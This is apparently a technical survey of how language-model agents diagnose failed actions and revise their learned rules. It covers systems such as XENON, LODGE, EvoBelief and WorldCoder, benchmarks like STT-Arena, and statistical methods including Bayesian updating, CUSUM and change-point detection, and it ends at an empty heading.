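The language model's first predictions for these items were entirely wrong, so XENON never made any of the items. It therefore had no record of redstone being used in anything and could not infer the need for it by analogy with other items. Its fallback was to gather eight of every material used before, and an agent may pick up redstone by chance while doing this. But STEVE-1 couldn't gather that much, and never collected more than seven pieces of gold in an episode in any of the experiments.

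The controller's weakness thus prevented the one test that might have revealed the rule. XENON could not detect this, because it counts an action as failed whether the rule was wrong or the controller got stuck. If it had recorded which materials it gathered, it could have told whether a test of the requirements had failed or never taken place.

Elimination also gets slower as the number of possible actions grows. In the text version, XENON needed about 1,400 steps to learn the graph with three actions, 4,000 with 15, and 10,000 with 45. With 45 actions, it has to fail at least 90 times before it revises an item's requirements. An agent at a command line can write an unlimited number of different commands, so it could never rule them all out. Lee and colleagues suggest revising the requirements after a fixed number of failures, regardless of which actions the agent has tried. This would be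 faster, but the agent would have weaker evidence that the requirements were wrong.

### Asking a language model for the cause

The language model in the self-correcting agent sometimes had the information it needed and still gave the wrong diagnosis. For the iron nugget, its prompt listed the requirements of the same three similar items, two of which need iron ingots, but the model repeated its original answer of iron ore and a crafting table. When asked why mining a nugget had failed, it attributed the failure to a lack of ore, although the inventory in the prompt contained two pieces of iron ore, and it chose "mine" again.

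In another example, the model explained a failure to get charcoal by saying that the agent already had enough, although the inventory contained none. But that prompt also described the failed plan as mining an iron nugget, so the record the model had to explain was faulty. The prompts for requirements also contained the model's failed guess, which it could copy, as in Gumaan's experiments with failed calls.

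XENON leaves failed actions out of the prompt and removes them from the list of options. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave the agents the correct graph and asked them to make redstone items in the text version. The language model never succeeded, either on its own or with self-correction, because it kept choosing wrong actions. When XENON removed the actions that had repeatedly failed, the same model always succeeded, even with 45 actions available. Choosing at random among the remaining actions worked well when there were few but became slow and unreliable as the number grew, so the model's knowledge was useful once XENON kept track of the failures.

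These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model that had to explain failures without an error message. *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model an easier version of the problem. Its system plans tasks for a simulated robot and writes rules for the robot's actions as it goes. Before each action, the system checks in the simulator that the rule's conditions hold, and afterwards it compares the predicted effects with the observed ones. If a check fails, a language model called the central error reasoner looks for the cause.

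The reasoner receives the history of earlier model calls and the mismatch or error message. It identifies the part to correct, which can be a rule, the plan, or the translation of a planned action into the robot's built-in skills, and suggests a fix. The system then goes back to the point where it introduced that part.

In one example, the robot tries to take a potato from a fridge and gets the error "Door of fridge_1 is not open". The reasoner concludes that the rule for picking up objects is incomplete and adds a condition that if the object is in a container that can be opened, the container must be open. If the rule had already included this condition, the same error would have meant that the plan was flawed. The error message made this diagnosis much easier than XENON's, since XENON would have learned only that the attempt had failed.

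With GPT-4.1-mini, the system solved 20 of 21 delivery tasks and 13 of 24 household tasks. A planner that received feedback from the same simulator, but had no separate reasoner and learned no rules, solved 17 delivery tasks and 13 household tasks. These results show that the whole system can work, but Kienle and colleagues do not measure how often the reasoner found the true cause. Their system also breaks tasks into smaller ones, which the simpler planner does not, so its better delivery result may not come from its diagnoses.

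The reasoner also has fewer causes to consider than an agent outside a simulator. The simulator is deterministic, the system has the full initial state, and the prompt states that the skills work correctly. This rules out noise, faulty skills and most false beliefs about the state. If a robot's gripper slipped in a real kitchen, a reasoner with the same instructions would have to attribute the failure to the rules, the plan or the translation. It could then add a false condition to a correct rule.

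One safeguard is to treat a diagnosis as a guess and test it. *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024) has a language model suggest possible causes of an error and write a new condition to address them. The system then checks whether the robot completes the task, meets a new error, or still has the old one. If the old error remains, the suggested cause was probably wrong or incomplete.

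### Hard limits mistaken for passing faults

Larger models also misread the causes of failures, even when the error message contains a strong clue. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 227 tasks in which the simulated environment changes partway through and disrupts the agent's original plan, such as when a warehouse closes or a ticket price rises. Claude-4.6-Opus did best of the 20 existing models tested, completing 35% of the tasks. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

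In one case, an agent has to book a flight from Shanghai to Paris via Amsterdam. During the booking, a new rule takes effect that requires a transit visa for this passenger. The booking tool returns an error stating that the passenger is ineligible for the routing. The agent tries two other formats for the passenger number and one for the flight number. It then checks whether the flight still has seats, takes the positive result as a sign that the error was temporary, and tries again. Finally, it switches to a route through Frankfurt, where the same visa rule applies, and the task fails.

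The message suggested an eligibility problem, but none of these attempts tested for one. Reformatting a number would help if the tool had misread it, and waiting would help if the fault were temporary. Trying a route outside Europe's Schengen area, such as through Istanbul or Doha, would have been a better test and could also have solved the problem.

Another agent has to start irrigating a field at seven in the morning. It looks up a watering schedule by name and learns that there isn't one with that name. It then guesses more than 20 other names, including "SCHED_C_1" and "tomato_south", and gets the same reply each time. The agent wrongly believes that a schedule exists, so it blames the name and never considers creating a schedule.

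Hui and colleagues identify misdiagnosis as a recurring pattern by comparing successful and failed runs, but they do not report how often it occurs. They do report a related measurement from thirty tasks that have no solution, where the agent must recognise this and tell the user. GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-4.6-Opus each did so 52% of the time, and the best model, Deepseek-V3.2, did so 63% of the time. A model that gives up easily would also do well on these tasks, so the score does not measure diagnosis alone.

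The researchers also tried to improve the behaviour of Qwen-3-4B, a small model, by training it on edited transcripts of successful runs. A language model edited the transcripts so that the planner in them favoured interpreting a failure over retrying blindly, checked the state again after a change, and verified the final result. The next table compares training on the original and edited transcripts.

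| Measure | Original transcripts | Edited transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks completed | 28% | 27% |
| Medium tasks completed | 17% | 17% |
| Hard tasks completed | 12% | 14% |
| Impossible tasks recognised and reported | 47% | 61% |
| Average number of tool calls | 33 | 15 |

The edited transcripts halved the number of tool calls and made the model better at recognising when to stop. The model completed about as many of the solvable tasks as before, so it had probably not just learned to give up sooner. But recognising that an obstacle is permanent did not make the model much better at finding a way around it.

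## Weighing a record of past outcomes against new evidence

If an agent has checked the network, the login and the command and still can't tell whether a rule is wrong, it has to weigh the latest failures against a record of past successes. In the shop, command D worked 20 times before today's error. If the agent gives those successes too much weight, it will keep running a command that an update has broken, but with too little weight on them it will abandon a correct rule after a single network fault.

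### The probability that the rule has changed

Bayes' theorem combines what the agent believed before a failure with how likely that failure is under each explanation. Suppose past updates suggest a 2% chance that last night's update changed D. If it did, D now fails every time; otherwise, D fails 15% of the time because of the network.

Imagine 1,000 mornings like this one. On 20 of them the update has changed D, and D fails on all 20. On the other 980, the network makes D fail 147 times. So D fails on 167 mornings, and the rule has changed on 20 of those, or about 12%. If the agent runs D again, it fails again on all 20 mornings with a change but on only about 22 of the 147 without one, so the probability of a change rises to 48%. After a third failure it is 86%, and after a fourth it is 98%. In general, after n failures in a row,

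P(changed) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.15ⁿ)

The formula leaves out the 20 past successes because they all came before the update, and D would have the same history whether or not the update changed it. They can affect only the formula's inputs. For example, if D stayed the same through many earlier updates, the agent should start with a lower probability that this one changed it.

The answer depends heavily on those inputs:

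| Chance of a change beforehand | Noise rate | After 1 failure | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 15% | 12% | 48% | 86% | 98% |
| 2% | 30% | 6% | 18% | 43% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 1% | 4% | 23% | 66% |
| 10% | 15% | 43% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 15% | 87% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

The agent is less sure after four failures with 30% noise than after three with 15% noise. In ScrambleToolBench, Toh and colleagues set the noise rate and the amount of change, but an agent in the shop has to estimate both. For example, a 50% prior might be reasonable if the release notes mention a change to D.

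The formula also assumes that network faults are independent. Suppose that after one network fault, an immediate retry fails 80% of the time because the fault is still there. A second failure is then nearly as likely without a change as with one, so it raises the probability of a change from 12% to about 15%, rather than to the 48% the formula gives. Waiting before the retry makes the second result more informative.

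If a changed D always fails, one success rules out the change. But an update may break D for only some deployments. If a changed D failed half the time, each failure would multiply the odds of a change by 3.3 instead of 6.7, and each success would cut them by about 40%.

### Keeping the probability outside the language model

A program can do this arithmetic exactly, so there is little reason to leave it to the language model. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) argues that a growing text history is a poor substitute for a probability. Even when two histories support the same belief, a language model may act differently on them because one is longer or lists events in a different order.

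Their engine is a separate program that stores a probability for each possible hidden state of the environment. A prediction step adjusts these probabilities for possible changes in the state since the last observation, and a correction step then updates them on the new observation using Bayes' theorem. The language model chooses an action from the probabilities alone, without access to the history. This design improved scores and calibration in a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors and in a simulated attack on a computer network.

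An earlier version of the paper mistakenly left out the prediction step, and omitting it gives wrong answers whenever the state can change. In the shop, the step matters if updates can arrive at any time rather than only overnight. With a 2% chance of a change before each run, the probabilities after one to four failures become 12%, 51%, 88% and 98%.

The engine must be given the probability of each change and each observation in advance. The researchers supplied these probabilities in the two test tasks, but the shop's agent would have to use estimates. As the table shows, a poor estimate of the noise can matter more than an extra failure.

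### Counting successes and failures

Many agents use simple counts instead. XENON, the Minecraft agent by Lee and colleagues, rules out an action once its failures outnumber its successes by two. After 20 successes, D would have to fail 22 times to be ruled out, although the Bayesian calculation puts the probability of a change at 98% after four failures. The count lets a success from last month cancel a failure from this morning. That is reasonable if the environment never changes, because both outcomes are then evidence about the same rule.

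Using the success rate doesn't solve the problem. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes a score called Memory Worth, the share of successes among the episodes in which an agent retrieved a given memory. After 20 successes and four failures, D's score would still be 83%. Simsek recommends storing both counts rather than only the ratio, because 80 successes out of 100 and 8 out of 10 give the same score, but the first is based on ten times as many episodes. Simsek also proves that the score converges to the true success rate, but the proof assumes that this rate stays constant, and after an update the agent doesn't know whether it has changed.

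Such a score can also drop because of failures the memory didn't cause. A useful memory can score badly if the agent mostly needs it for hard tasks. In Simsek's simulations, the scores ranked memories almost correctly when the agent retrieved them at random (a rank correlation of 0.89 with their true usefulness). When task difficulty affected which memories the agent retrieved, the correlation fell to about −0.33.

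WorldEvolver, the system by Zhang and colleagues that writes a rule after a mismatch, gives each new rule a score of 1. Each later observation that supports or contradicts the rule raises or lowers its score by 1/N, where N is the number of stored rules. The world model receives only rules with a score above zero. With ten stored rules, each contradiction subtracts 0.1, so the world model stops receiving a new rule after ten contradictions. A rule that 20 observations have supported has a score of 3, so it would take 30 contradictions to reach zero.

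If N stays the same, this is the counting test again, in the form F ≥ S + N. Every rule therefore survives more contradictions as the store grows. With 50 rules, a rule with 20 supporting observations would survive 69 contradictions, although the number of other rules has no bearing on whether this one is true. A new rule also starts above zero, so it can influence predictions before any further observation has tested it. These scores may do little harm in the text games Zhang and colleagues used, where the rules stay fixed, but they would react very slowly to an update in the shop.

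### The price of forgetting

A simple remedy is to give older outcomes less weight. Suppose the agent multiplies both counts by 0.8 at each trial and then adds the new outcome. After 20 successes in a row, S is 4.9 instead of 20. Six failures then reduce S to 1.3 and raise F to 3.7, which meets the test F ≥ S + 2. Without discounting, this would take 22 failures. If the agent starts discounting only after the update, with S at 20, it needs ten failures to meet the test.

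The total of the two counts can never exceed 1/(1 − discount), which limits how much the agent can remember:

| Discount at each trial | Most evidence the counts can hold | Failures needed after 20 successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 22 |
| 0.9 | 10 trials | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 trials | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 trials | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 trials | Never |

With a discount of 0.5, F never quite reaches 2, so the agent would never give up the rule. A discount and a threshold can each look reasonable but fail when used together.

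Discounting old outcomes gives chance more influence. For example, a command might work 60% of the time on a worse network than the shop's. After 60 successes and 40 failures, an agent using plain counts would need 22 more failures in a row to reject the command. With a discount of 0.8, the counts hover around 3 successes and 2 failures, and four failures in a row are enough. There is a 2.6% chance that the next four attempts all fail, so the agent would probably reject the command sooner or later even though nothing had changed. It would also have lost the long record from which it could have learned that such runs are normal.

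### Detecting a change

Fading treats all old evidence as slightly less relevant. But an update makes all the evidence from before it irrelevant at once, while evidence from after it stays fully relevant. Change-point detection looks for when the update happened.

One method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which statisticians have used in quality control since the 1950s. It adds a score for each outcome, positive for a failure and negative for a success, but never lets the total fall below zero:

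Tₙ = max(0, Tₙ₋₁ + score)

The method reports a change when T reaches a threshold. T can't fall below zero, so once it is at zero, further successes of a command don't increase the number of later failures needed to reach the threshold.

In the shop, where a changed D always fails, a success shows that D had not yet changed and resets T to zero, so the method amounts to counting failures since the last success. If the agent reports a change after two failures in a row, an unchanged D will trigger a false alarm about once every 51 runs. Requiring three failures reduces this to about once every 350 runs, and requiring four reduces it to about once every 2,300. Each additional failure required delays the detection of a real change by one run.

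If the change is only partial, the agent has to choose the scores more carefully. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which the failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. A failure is five times as likely after the change as before it, while a success is only slightly less likely. Taking logarithms of these ratios lets the agent add up the evidence from separate outcomes. A failure scores ln(0.25/0.05) = 1.61 and a success scores ln(0.75/0.95) = −0.24, so one failure should count as much as about seven successes.

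Equal weights work badly in this case because successes still outnumber failures by three to one after the change. Without the floor at zero, the total tends to keep falling away from the threshold. Zhou and colleagues calculate that ExpeL, an agent that adds or subtracts one point per vote on each stored lesson, would have at least an 89% chance of never deleting a lesson whose failure rate had risen in this way. With the floor and the seven-to-one weights, detection takes about 41 uses, with one false alarm in roughly 160,000 uses. Even with the right weights, detecting a partial change takes dozens of observations, compared with three or four if the command stops working completely.

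Zhou and colleagues also tested this on five language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about a database of facts and stored solutions for later use, and the researchers edited some of the facts. Of the 156 stored solutions that went out of date, about half were still in use at the end under two methods based on equal votes, compared with 2% under the weighted method. Removing an outdated solution took an average of about 4,000 uses with equal votes and 67 with the right weights. These tests relied on a program that checked whether answers were right, which an agent may not have.

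Caution can also reduce accuracy. In a test with real edits to Wikidata, where only about 3% of a typical stored solution's answers changed each year, the counting methods gave more outdated answers than a stricter method that required proof before using a solution. But the counting methods were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall because they started using good solutions sooner.

### Estimating when the change happened

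CUSUM needs an estimate of how often the command will fail after a change. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by assigning a probability to every possible run length, which is the time since the last change. After each new outcome, the run length either grows by one or resets to zero, and the probability of a reset at a given step is the hazard rate. The prediction for each run length uses only the data since that run began, so evidence from before a suspected change doesn't affect it.

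Suppose the shop's agent knows nothing about the network and estimates D's failure rate from D's own record, with every rate equally likely at first. After 20 successes, it estimates a 1/22 probability that the next run will fail. If nothing has changed, the probability of three failures in a row is 1/22 × 2/23 × 3/24, or about 0.0005. If D changed just before the first failure, the estimate starts afresh, and the probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 0.25. With a hazard rate of 2%, and comparing only these two explanations, the probability that D changed is 91%.

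If D had worked only twice before the three failures, that probability would be 9%. Here, a long record of success makes a change easier to detect because it makes the failures more surprising, whereas in a plain count it makes a change harder to detect.

The hazard rate is still a guess. As *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explains, a higher rate makes the method more sensitive. An agent that sets it too high will mistake ordinary noise for changes. If the agent can read an update log, it may not need to guess, since it can start a new record for D whenever the log lists a relevant update. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of restart, with statistical detection as a backup for unannounced changes.

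### How EvoBelief decides which rules to trust

The methods described so far track whether one known rule still works. EvoBelief, Wang and colleagues' system that separates rules from state beliefs, must also decide when to trust a newly written rule. It starts with no learned rules. When a prediction fails, or when the agent doesn't know something that would affect its next decision, EvoBelief writes a hypothesis of the form C ∧ A ⇒ Y (under condition C, action A produces outcome Y). It may write several rival hypotheses about the same event.

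The event that suggested a hypothesis can't validate it on its own, because the agent wrote the hypothesis to fit that event and so the event could not have contradicted it. To find out whether the temperature, the heating time or the vessel ruined compound X, the agent needs a later observation in which these conditions differ.

A hypothesis becomes a validated rule, which the system may use in predictions and plans, when

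(episodes ≥ τ₁) and (bindings ≥ τ₂) and (independent tests ≥ τ₃)

If a rule carries over between episodes, its support must come from at least two episodes and two bindings. A binding is the particular object to which the agent applied the rule, such as one batch of a compound. A rule about all compounds also needs evidence from more than one compound.

All measurements from one experiment count as a single test, so that the same evidence isn't counted more than once. A success that came about because the agent followed the rule doesn't count as new independent support for it, so a rule can't gain support just by being used. An outcome that every rival hypothesis predicted supports none of them over the others.

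The system also limits what can count against a rule. It marks a test as inconclusive if condition C didn't hold or the outcome wasn't visible. It ignores failures caused by the harness, such as a badly formatted command or a lost connection. In the shop, a recognisable network timeout wouldn't count against D, but an ambiguous error might.

A valid counterexample can have three effects:

- If the remaining evidence still supports part of the rule, the system narrows it. For example, if D fails for the payment service but still works for the website, the rule would cover only the website.
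- If the narrower rule no longer has enough support, the system demotes it. The agent stops using it, but later evidence can restore it.
- If repeated counterexamples leave no supporting evidence, the system retires the rule.

To detect drift, the system starts a new record after counterexamples in two different episodes and stops counting earlier successes. This is a simple form of change-point detection.

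The language model that proposes actions has no access to the rules. Ordinary code checks which validated rules apply to each proposal and corrects the predicted outcome. The code can reject an action that a rule predicts will fail, or combine several rules into a short plan and carry out the plan's first step instead.

### EvoBelief in environments with fixed rules

One ALFWorld task was to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. An agent without learned rules, holding the mug at a countertop, tried to cool it with a fridge on the other side of the kitchen. It predicted that this would work, saw that nothing happened, and never recovered in its 50 decisions. EvoBelief had already learned from bread and lettuce that cooling works only if the agent stands at the open fridge with the object in hand, so it went to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

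Wang and colleagues ran each agent once on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The frozen world model in the table uses the same planner and predictor as EvoBelief but no learned rules. "With memory" means the planner could see up to four similar events from earlier tasks.

| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 with memory | GPT-5.4 with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 34% | 46% | 46% | 50% |
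| Frozen world model | 43% | 45% | 57% | 55% |
| WorldEvolver | 35% | 62% | 59% | 72% |
| EvoBelief | 66% | 76% | 69% | 77% |

EvoBelief clearly outperformed the frozen world model in all four comparisons. It also clearly outperformed WorldEvolver in three of them, but with GPT-5.4 and memory its lead was too small to rule out chance. The gain over the frozen model was smaller with memory, so stored events and explicit rules partly provide the same information.

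The system needed only eight to ten rules, and over 80% of the decisions that used a rule were in a different type of task from the one where the system had validated it. Rules changed 1,115 decisions across the four settings. The predicted effect fully appeared in 907 cases and could not be fully observed in 199, usually because the agent had reached a closed container. In the other nine, the game rejected the action.

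In ScienceWorld, EvoBelief completed 64% to 72% of tasks, 13 to 21 percentage points more than the frozen model. It scored 4 to 12 points higher than WorldEvolver, but none of these differences was statistically clear. Experiments changed the agent's behaviour in ScienceWorld more often than validated rules did.

A third environment, DiscoveryWorld, tests whether an agent can find laws it could not have known in advance. In one set of tasks, a reactor starts only at a frequency that depends on a property of a crystal. GPT-5.4 with EvoBelief had to find the property and the formula, then predict the frequency for a new crystal before testing it. It completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three other agents completed none. In a second set, about which nutrients make a plant grow, it completed 9 of 12 normal tasks and 10 of 12 harder ones. The best of the other agents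 completed 6 and 9, a difference that could be due to chance.

An early version of the system failed on the plant tasks, partly because it retired correct rules. When no plant grew, it counted this against its rule about nutrients, even though there was no seed in the soil. Wang and colleagues then changed the system so that a missing plant counted as a counterexample only after the agent had planted a seed, supplied the nutrients and waited long enough. A failure record needs to show whether a rule's conditions held, because a failure is evidence against the rule only if they did.

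### A silent change of keys

Wang and colleagues tested drift in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent has 24 steps to unlock a door between two rooms and lift a box in the far room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent is not told about the change.

In the simplest version, this is the only surprise. In the box version, the agent can lift the box only after closing the door behind it and emptying its hands. In the two-stage version, the key unlocks the door but doesn't open it, and the agent has to put the key down and try the door again. The table gives success rates with Claude Haiku 4.5 before and after the change of keys.

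| Version | Frozen world model | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 48%, then 50% | 20%, then 27% | 83%, then 78% |
| Box | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 62%, then 95% |
| Two-stage | 2%, then 0% | 7%, then 17% | 78%, then 82% |

By episode 6 of one run of the box version, the system had validated the rule that the blue key opens the locked door, and it used this rule until episode 20. The rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, so the system discarded the earlier evidence and began to experiment again. It succeeded in episode 24, and in episode 26 it validated a new rule for the green key. Success rates in the harder versions were higher after the change partly because the first 20 episodes include the time the agent needed to learn everything else.

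The researchers had used some of these room layouts while developing the system, so they also tested the two harder versions on new ones. EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of episodes and the frozen world model in 1.3%. When they also swapped the names of the colours and rooms, the success rates were 80.8% and 7.1%, so the rules did not depend on those names. The gap is this large partly because the tasks require a step the language model doesn't expect and leave little time to find it by accident. The simplest version gives a better idea of the benefit when the model's knowledge is mostly right, with success rates of about 81% and 49%.

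### Which parts of EvoBelief mattered

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system in the two harder MiniGrid versions. They used one set of layouts for the first two rows and another for the last two.

| Change to EvoBelief | Success with the change | Success of the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without learned rules | 0.4% | 79.2% |
| Run no experiments | 0.4% | 79.2% |
| Learn rules but never carry out plans based on them | 57.1% | 69.6% |
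| Use a rule after its first supporting observation | 68.3% | 69.6% |

Without experiments, the agent never gathered enough evidence to validate the important rules. Experiments also helped directly, because testing a key often opened the door. That is why the agent succeeded in 57% of episodes even when it could not carry out plans based on its rules.

The last row shows that waiting for independent support, the feature that most distinguishes EvoBelief, made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid being deterministic, so a key that opens a door once will open it again under the same conditions. Waiting should matter more in environments where a single observation can mislead, but they did not test it in one.

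The EvoBelief paper also acknowledges that random effects call for statistical tests instead of fixed counts. In the shop, the network fails 15% of the time. If two failures on different days were enough to discard D's record, regardless of what happened between them, a correct D would have an 82% chance of losing its record within 20 deployments. A better system for the shop might keep EvoBelief's restrictions on what counts as evidence, but use the probability of a change to decide when to start a new record.

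### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

When the agent stops trusting a rule, it may also have to give up conclusions it drew from it. Suppose the shop's agent ran D, assumed that the new version was live, and concluded that customers could see the new prices and that it could delete the old version. If D no longer deploys anything, the agent no longer has grounds for any of these three beliefs, but lowering the score of the rule about D would leave them in place.

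Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, trace work on this problem to truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979. Such a system stores each belief with the reasons for it. When a reason fails, the system finds the beliefs that depend on it and withdraws those that no longer have enough support. If the shop's agent had also seen the new prices on the website, that belief would survive, because it would have a second reason.

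Sometimes the evidence doesn't determine which belief to give up. In an example adapted by Almeida and Casals, John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. Massaguassú therefore seems to be in Portugal. When we learn that it is in Brazil, we have to give up one of our beliefs, but it could be John's birthplace, Pedro's birthplace or the claim that they are compatriots.

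The standard theory of such changes dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It distinguishes adding a belief (expansion), removing one (contraction), and adding one while removing whatever conflicts with it (revision). AGM requires the agent to rank its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up, but has little guidance on how to produce the ranking. Probabilities like the ones for D could supply part of the ranking. Exact revision is also too slow for large collections of beliefs in the worst case, so practical systems have to approximate it. The shop's agent would already benefit from storing, with each conclusion, the rules it relied on. When D comes into doubt, the agent could then find the decision to delete the old version and put the deletion on hold.

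## How the world model is rewritten after a failure

Once the shop's agent has concluded from the evidence that its rule about command D is wrong, it has to write a better one. The new rule should predict both the failure that exposed the error and the outcomes that the old rule got right, and it should leave the planner some way to reach the goal. A rule that D never works would account for the failure, but it would contradict 20 past successes and leave the agent unable to use D.

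### A patch that breaks an old case

As a program, the rule about D takes three lines:

```python
def run_D(service, tests_passed):
    if tests_passed: return "new version live"
    return "old version live"
```

Suppose the shop has several services, and D has just failed for the payments service even though the tests had passed. A language model that sees this failure might rewrite the condition in the second line in either of two ways:

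- Patch A: `if tests_passed and service == "website"`
- Patch B: `if tests_passed and service != "payments"`

The table compares each version's predictions with four stored transitions (records of a situation, an action and its outcome).

| Service and tests | Version live afterwards | Original | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, tests passed | New | Right | Right | Right |
| Search page, tests passed | New | Right | Wrong | Right |
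| Website, tests failed | Old | Right | Right | Right |
| Payments, tests passed | Old | Wrong | Right | Right |

Both patches account for the new failure, but Patch A breaks the prediction for the search page. The agent can discover this without running D again by running the patched program on the stored transitions. Programmers call this a regression test, and Li and colleagues list this kind of replay as one advantage of writing a world model as code.

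Patch B passes the regression tests but could still be wrong, because the tests can only reject patches that contradict something the agent has already seen. If D actually fails for every service that needs a manager's approval, Patch B is correct about payments but will be wrong about the next service that needs approval.

The tests can also reject a correct patch. If an overnight update changed D, a program that describes D's new behaviour will fail on successes recorded before the update. If a network fault caused one of the stored failures, a correct program will mispredict that transition. The harness should therefore exclude from the tests any transition that a confirmed update or a network fault has made misleading.

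### Fitting every stored transition

Much of the later work on repairing world models written as code builds on *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024). In WorldCoder, GPT-4 writes a Python program with one function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward and whether the agent has reached its goal. An ordinary search algorithm, rather than GPT-4, then uses the program to choose the agent's actions.

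The agent works in a loop:

1. It explores at random until it has stored at least ten transitions in a replay buffer, which is a record of everything it has experienced.
2. If the program breaks either of two constraints, called fit and optimism below, GPT-4 repairs it.
3. The planner uses the program to choose the next action, except that 5% of actions are random.
4. The agent stores the outcome and returns to step 2.

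The fit constraint requires that, for every stored transition,

T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(s, a, s′) = (r, d)

Here T̂ is the program's prediction of the next state after action a in state s, and s′ is the state that actually followed. R̂ is its prediction of the reward r and of d, which records whether the episode ended. The constraint is a regression test that the program must pass on every transition in the agent's history.

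When the program fails, the harness prompts GPT-4 to correct it, supplying the code and some of the transitions the code got wrong. This repeats until the program meets both constraints. Tang and colleagues argue that repair works well for world models because these models tend to have many special cases but little intricate logic, and a few examples are often enough to work out each case.

### Requiring that the goal is reachable

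A program can fit all the data and still be useless for planning. In Tang and colleagues' example from the grid world MiniGrid, the agent has to pick up a box in a room behind a locked door. Its first random actions only turned it left and right, so GPT-4 wrote a program in which turning was the only action that did anything. The program agreed with every stored transition, but no plan could reach the box under it.

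The optimism constraint rules out such programs. It requires that there is some sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that, according to T̂, leads from the starting state to a state where R̂ predicts a positive reward and the end of the episode. To meet it, GPT-4 has to guess what untried actions do. The agent then tests the guesses by trying to carry out the plan:

| What the program assumed | What happened | What GPT-4 changed |
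|---|---|---|
| Only walls block movement | The locked door blocked the agent | Locked doors block movement |
| The agent picks up a key by standing on it | The key blocked the agent | The agent can pick up an object in front of it |
| The key changes the door to "unlocked" | The door changed to "open" | The key opens the door |
| The agent can pick up the box while holding the key | It could not | The agent must put the key down first |

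After the last correction, the agent completed the task.

If a program meets both constraints, carrying out its plan has two possible results. Either the agent reaches the goal, or some step turns out differently from the prediction and gives the agent a counterexample. Tang and colleagues use this to prove that the agent needs at most

D × (K + 1)

actions to reach the goal. D is the environment's diameter, the number of actions needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others, meaning that for each one, some candidate program fits all the rest but gets that one wrong. If D is 20 and K is 9, the limit is 200 actions. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the planner is optimal, that a correct program is among the candidates, and that the agent always has a program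 that meets both constraints.

By design, optimism leads the planner to choose plans that the model may overrate. This is acceptable here because each failed plan uses at most D actions and rules out a false program.

### Choosing which program to repair

After a few repairs, WorldCoder has several imperfect programs. Repairing only the best one could waste many attempts if its basic design is wrong, so WorldCoder sometimes goes back and repairs another.

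It first gives each program a score h, the share of checks the program passes. Suppose the agent has stored 50 transitions and 5 starting states, for a total of 55 checks. A program that predicts 44 transitions correctly scores 44/55, or 0.8. The starting states, which test optimism, add to the score only when the program fits all 50 transitions.

A method called REx then chooses a program to repair. Tang, Hu and colleagues describe it in a separate 2024 paper, *Code Repair with LLMs Gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*. REx represents the unknown chance that repairing a program will succeed by a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability:

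θ ~ Beta(1 + C × h, 1 + C × (1 − h) + N)

N is the number of unsuccessful repairs of that program so far, and C sets how much weight the score gets. REx uses Thompson sampling to choose which program to repair. It draws a random value of θ from each program's distribution, then repairs the program with the highest draw.

With C = 20, a new program that scores 0.8 has an average θ of 17/22, or 0.77, while one that scores 0.6 has an average of 0.59, so REx will usually repair the first. After seven unsuccessful repairs of the first program, its average falls to 0.59, and REx is about equally likely to choose either program next.

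### How much experience WorldCoder needs

In the box task, WorldCoder learned a correct program in at most 100 actions. PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, had not received enough reward to learn from after 300 million actions. WorldCoder also failed without the optimism constraint, because it was very unlikely to find the box by acting at random.

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, WorldCoder learned a usable program from its first 50 actions, whereas deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Much of this advantage probably comes from text about Sokoban in GPT-4's training data. But a ReAct agent with the same background knowledge solved only 15% of basic levels, and WorldCoder also learned a modified game with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. Learning the game took about 400,000 tokens and cost $15, and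 the agent could then play without calling GPT-4 again.

WorldCoder also learned to do chores in a version of ALFWorld that gave it a structured description of the state. Its program grew to more than 250 lines, and the agent typically needed about 20 exploratory steps to complete its first task. Later failures led to small corrections, such as adding the rule that the agent can't take an object out of a closed container.

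These programs cannot represent chance. In the shop, D can succeed on one attempt and time out on the next in what looks like the same state, and no deterministic program can predict both outcomes. A program could then meet the fit constraint only if GPT-4 invented a difference between the two attempts. WorldCoder also assumes that the agent sees the whole state as a list of objects and their properties. Later work has relaxed this assumption. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* covers ten games, five of which hide part of the state from the players.

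### Rules for what the language model gets wrong

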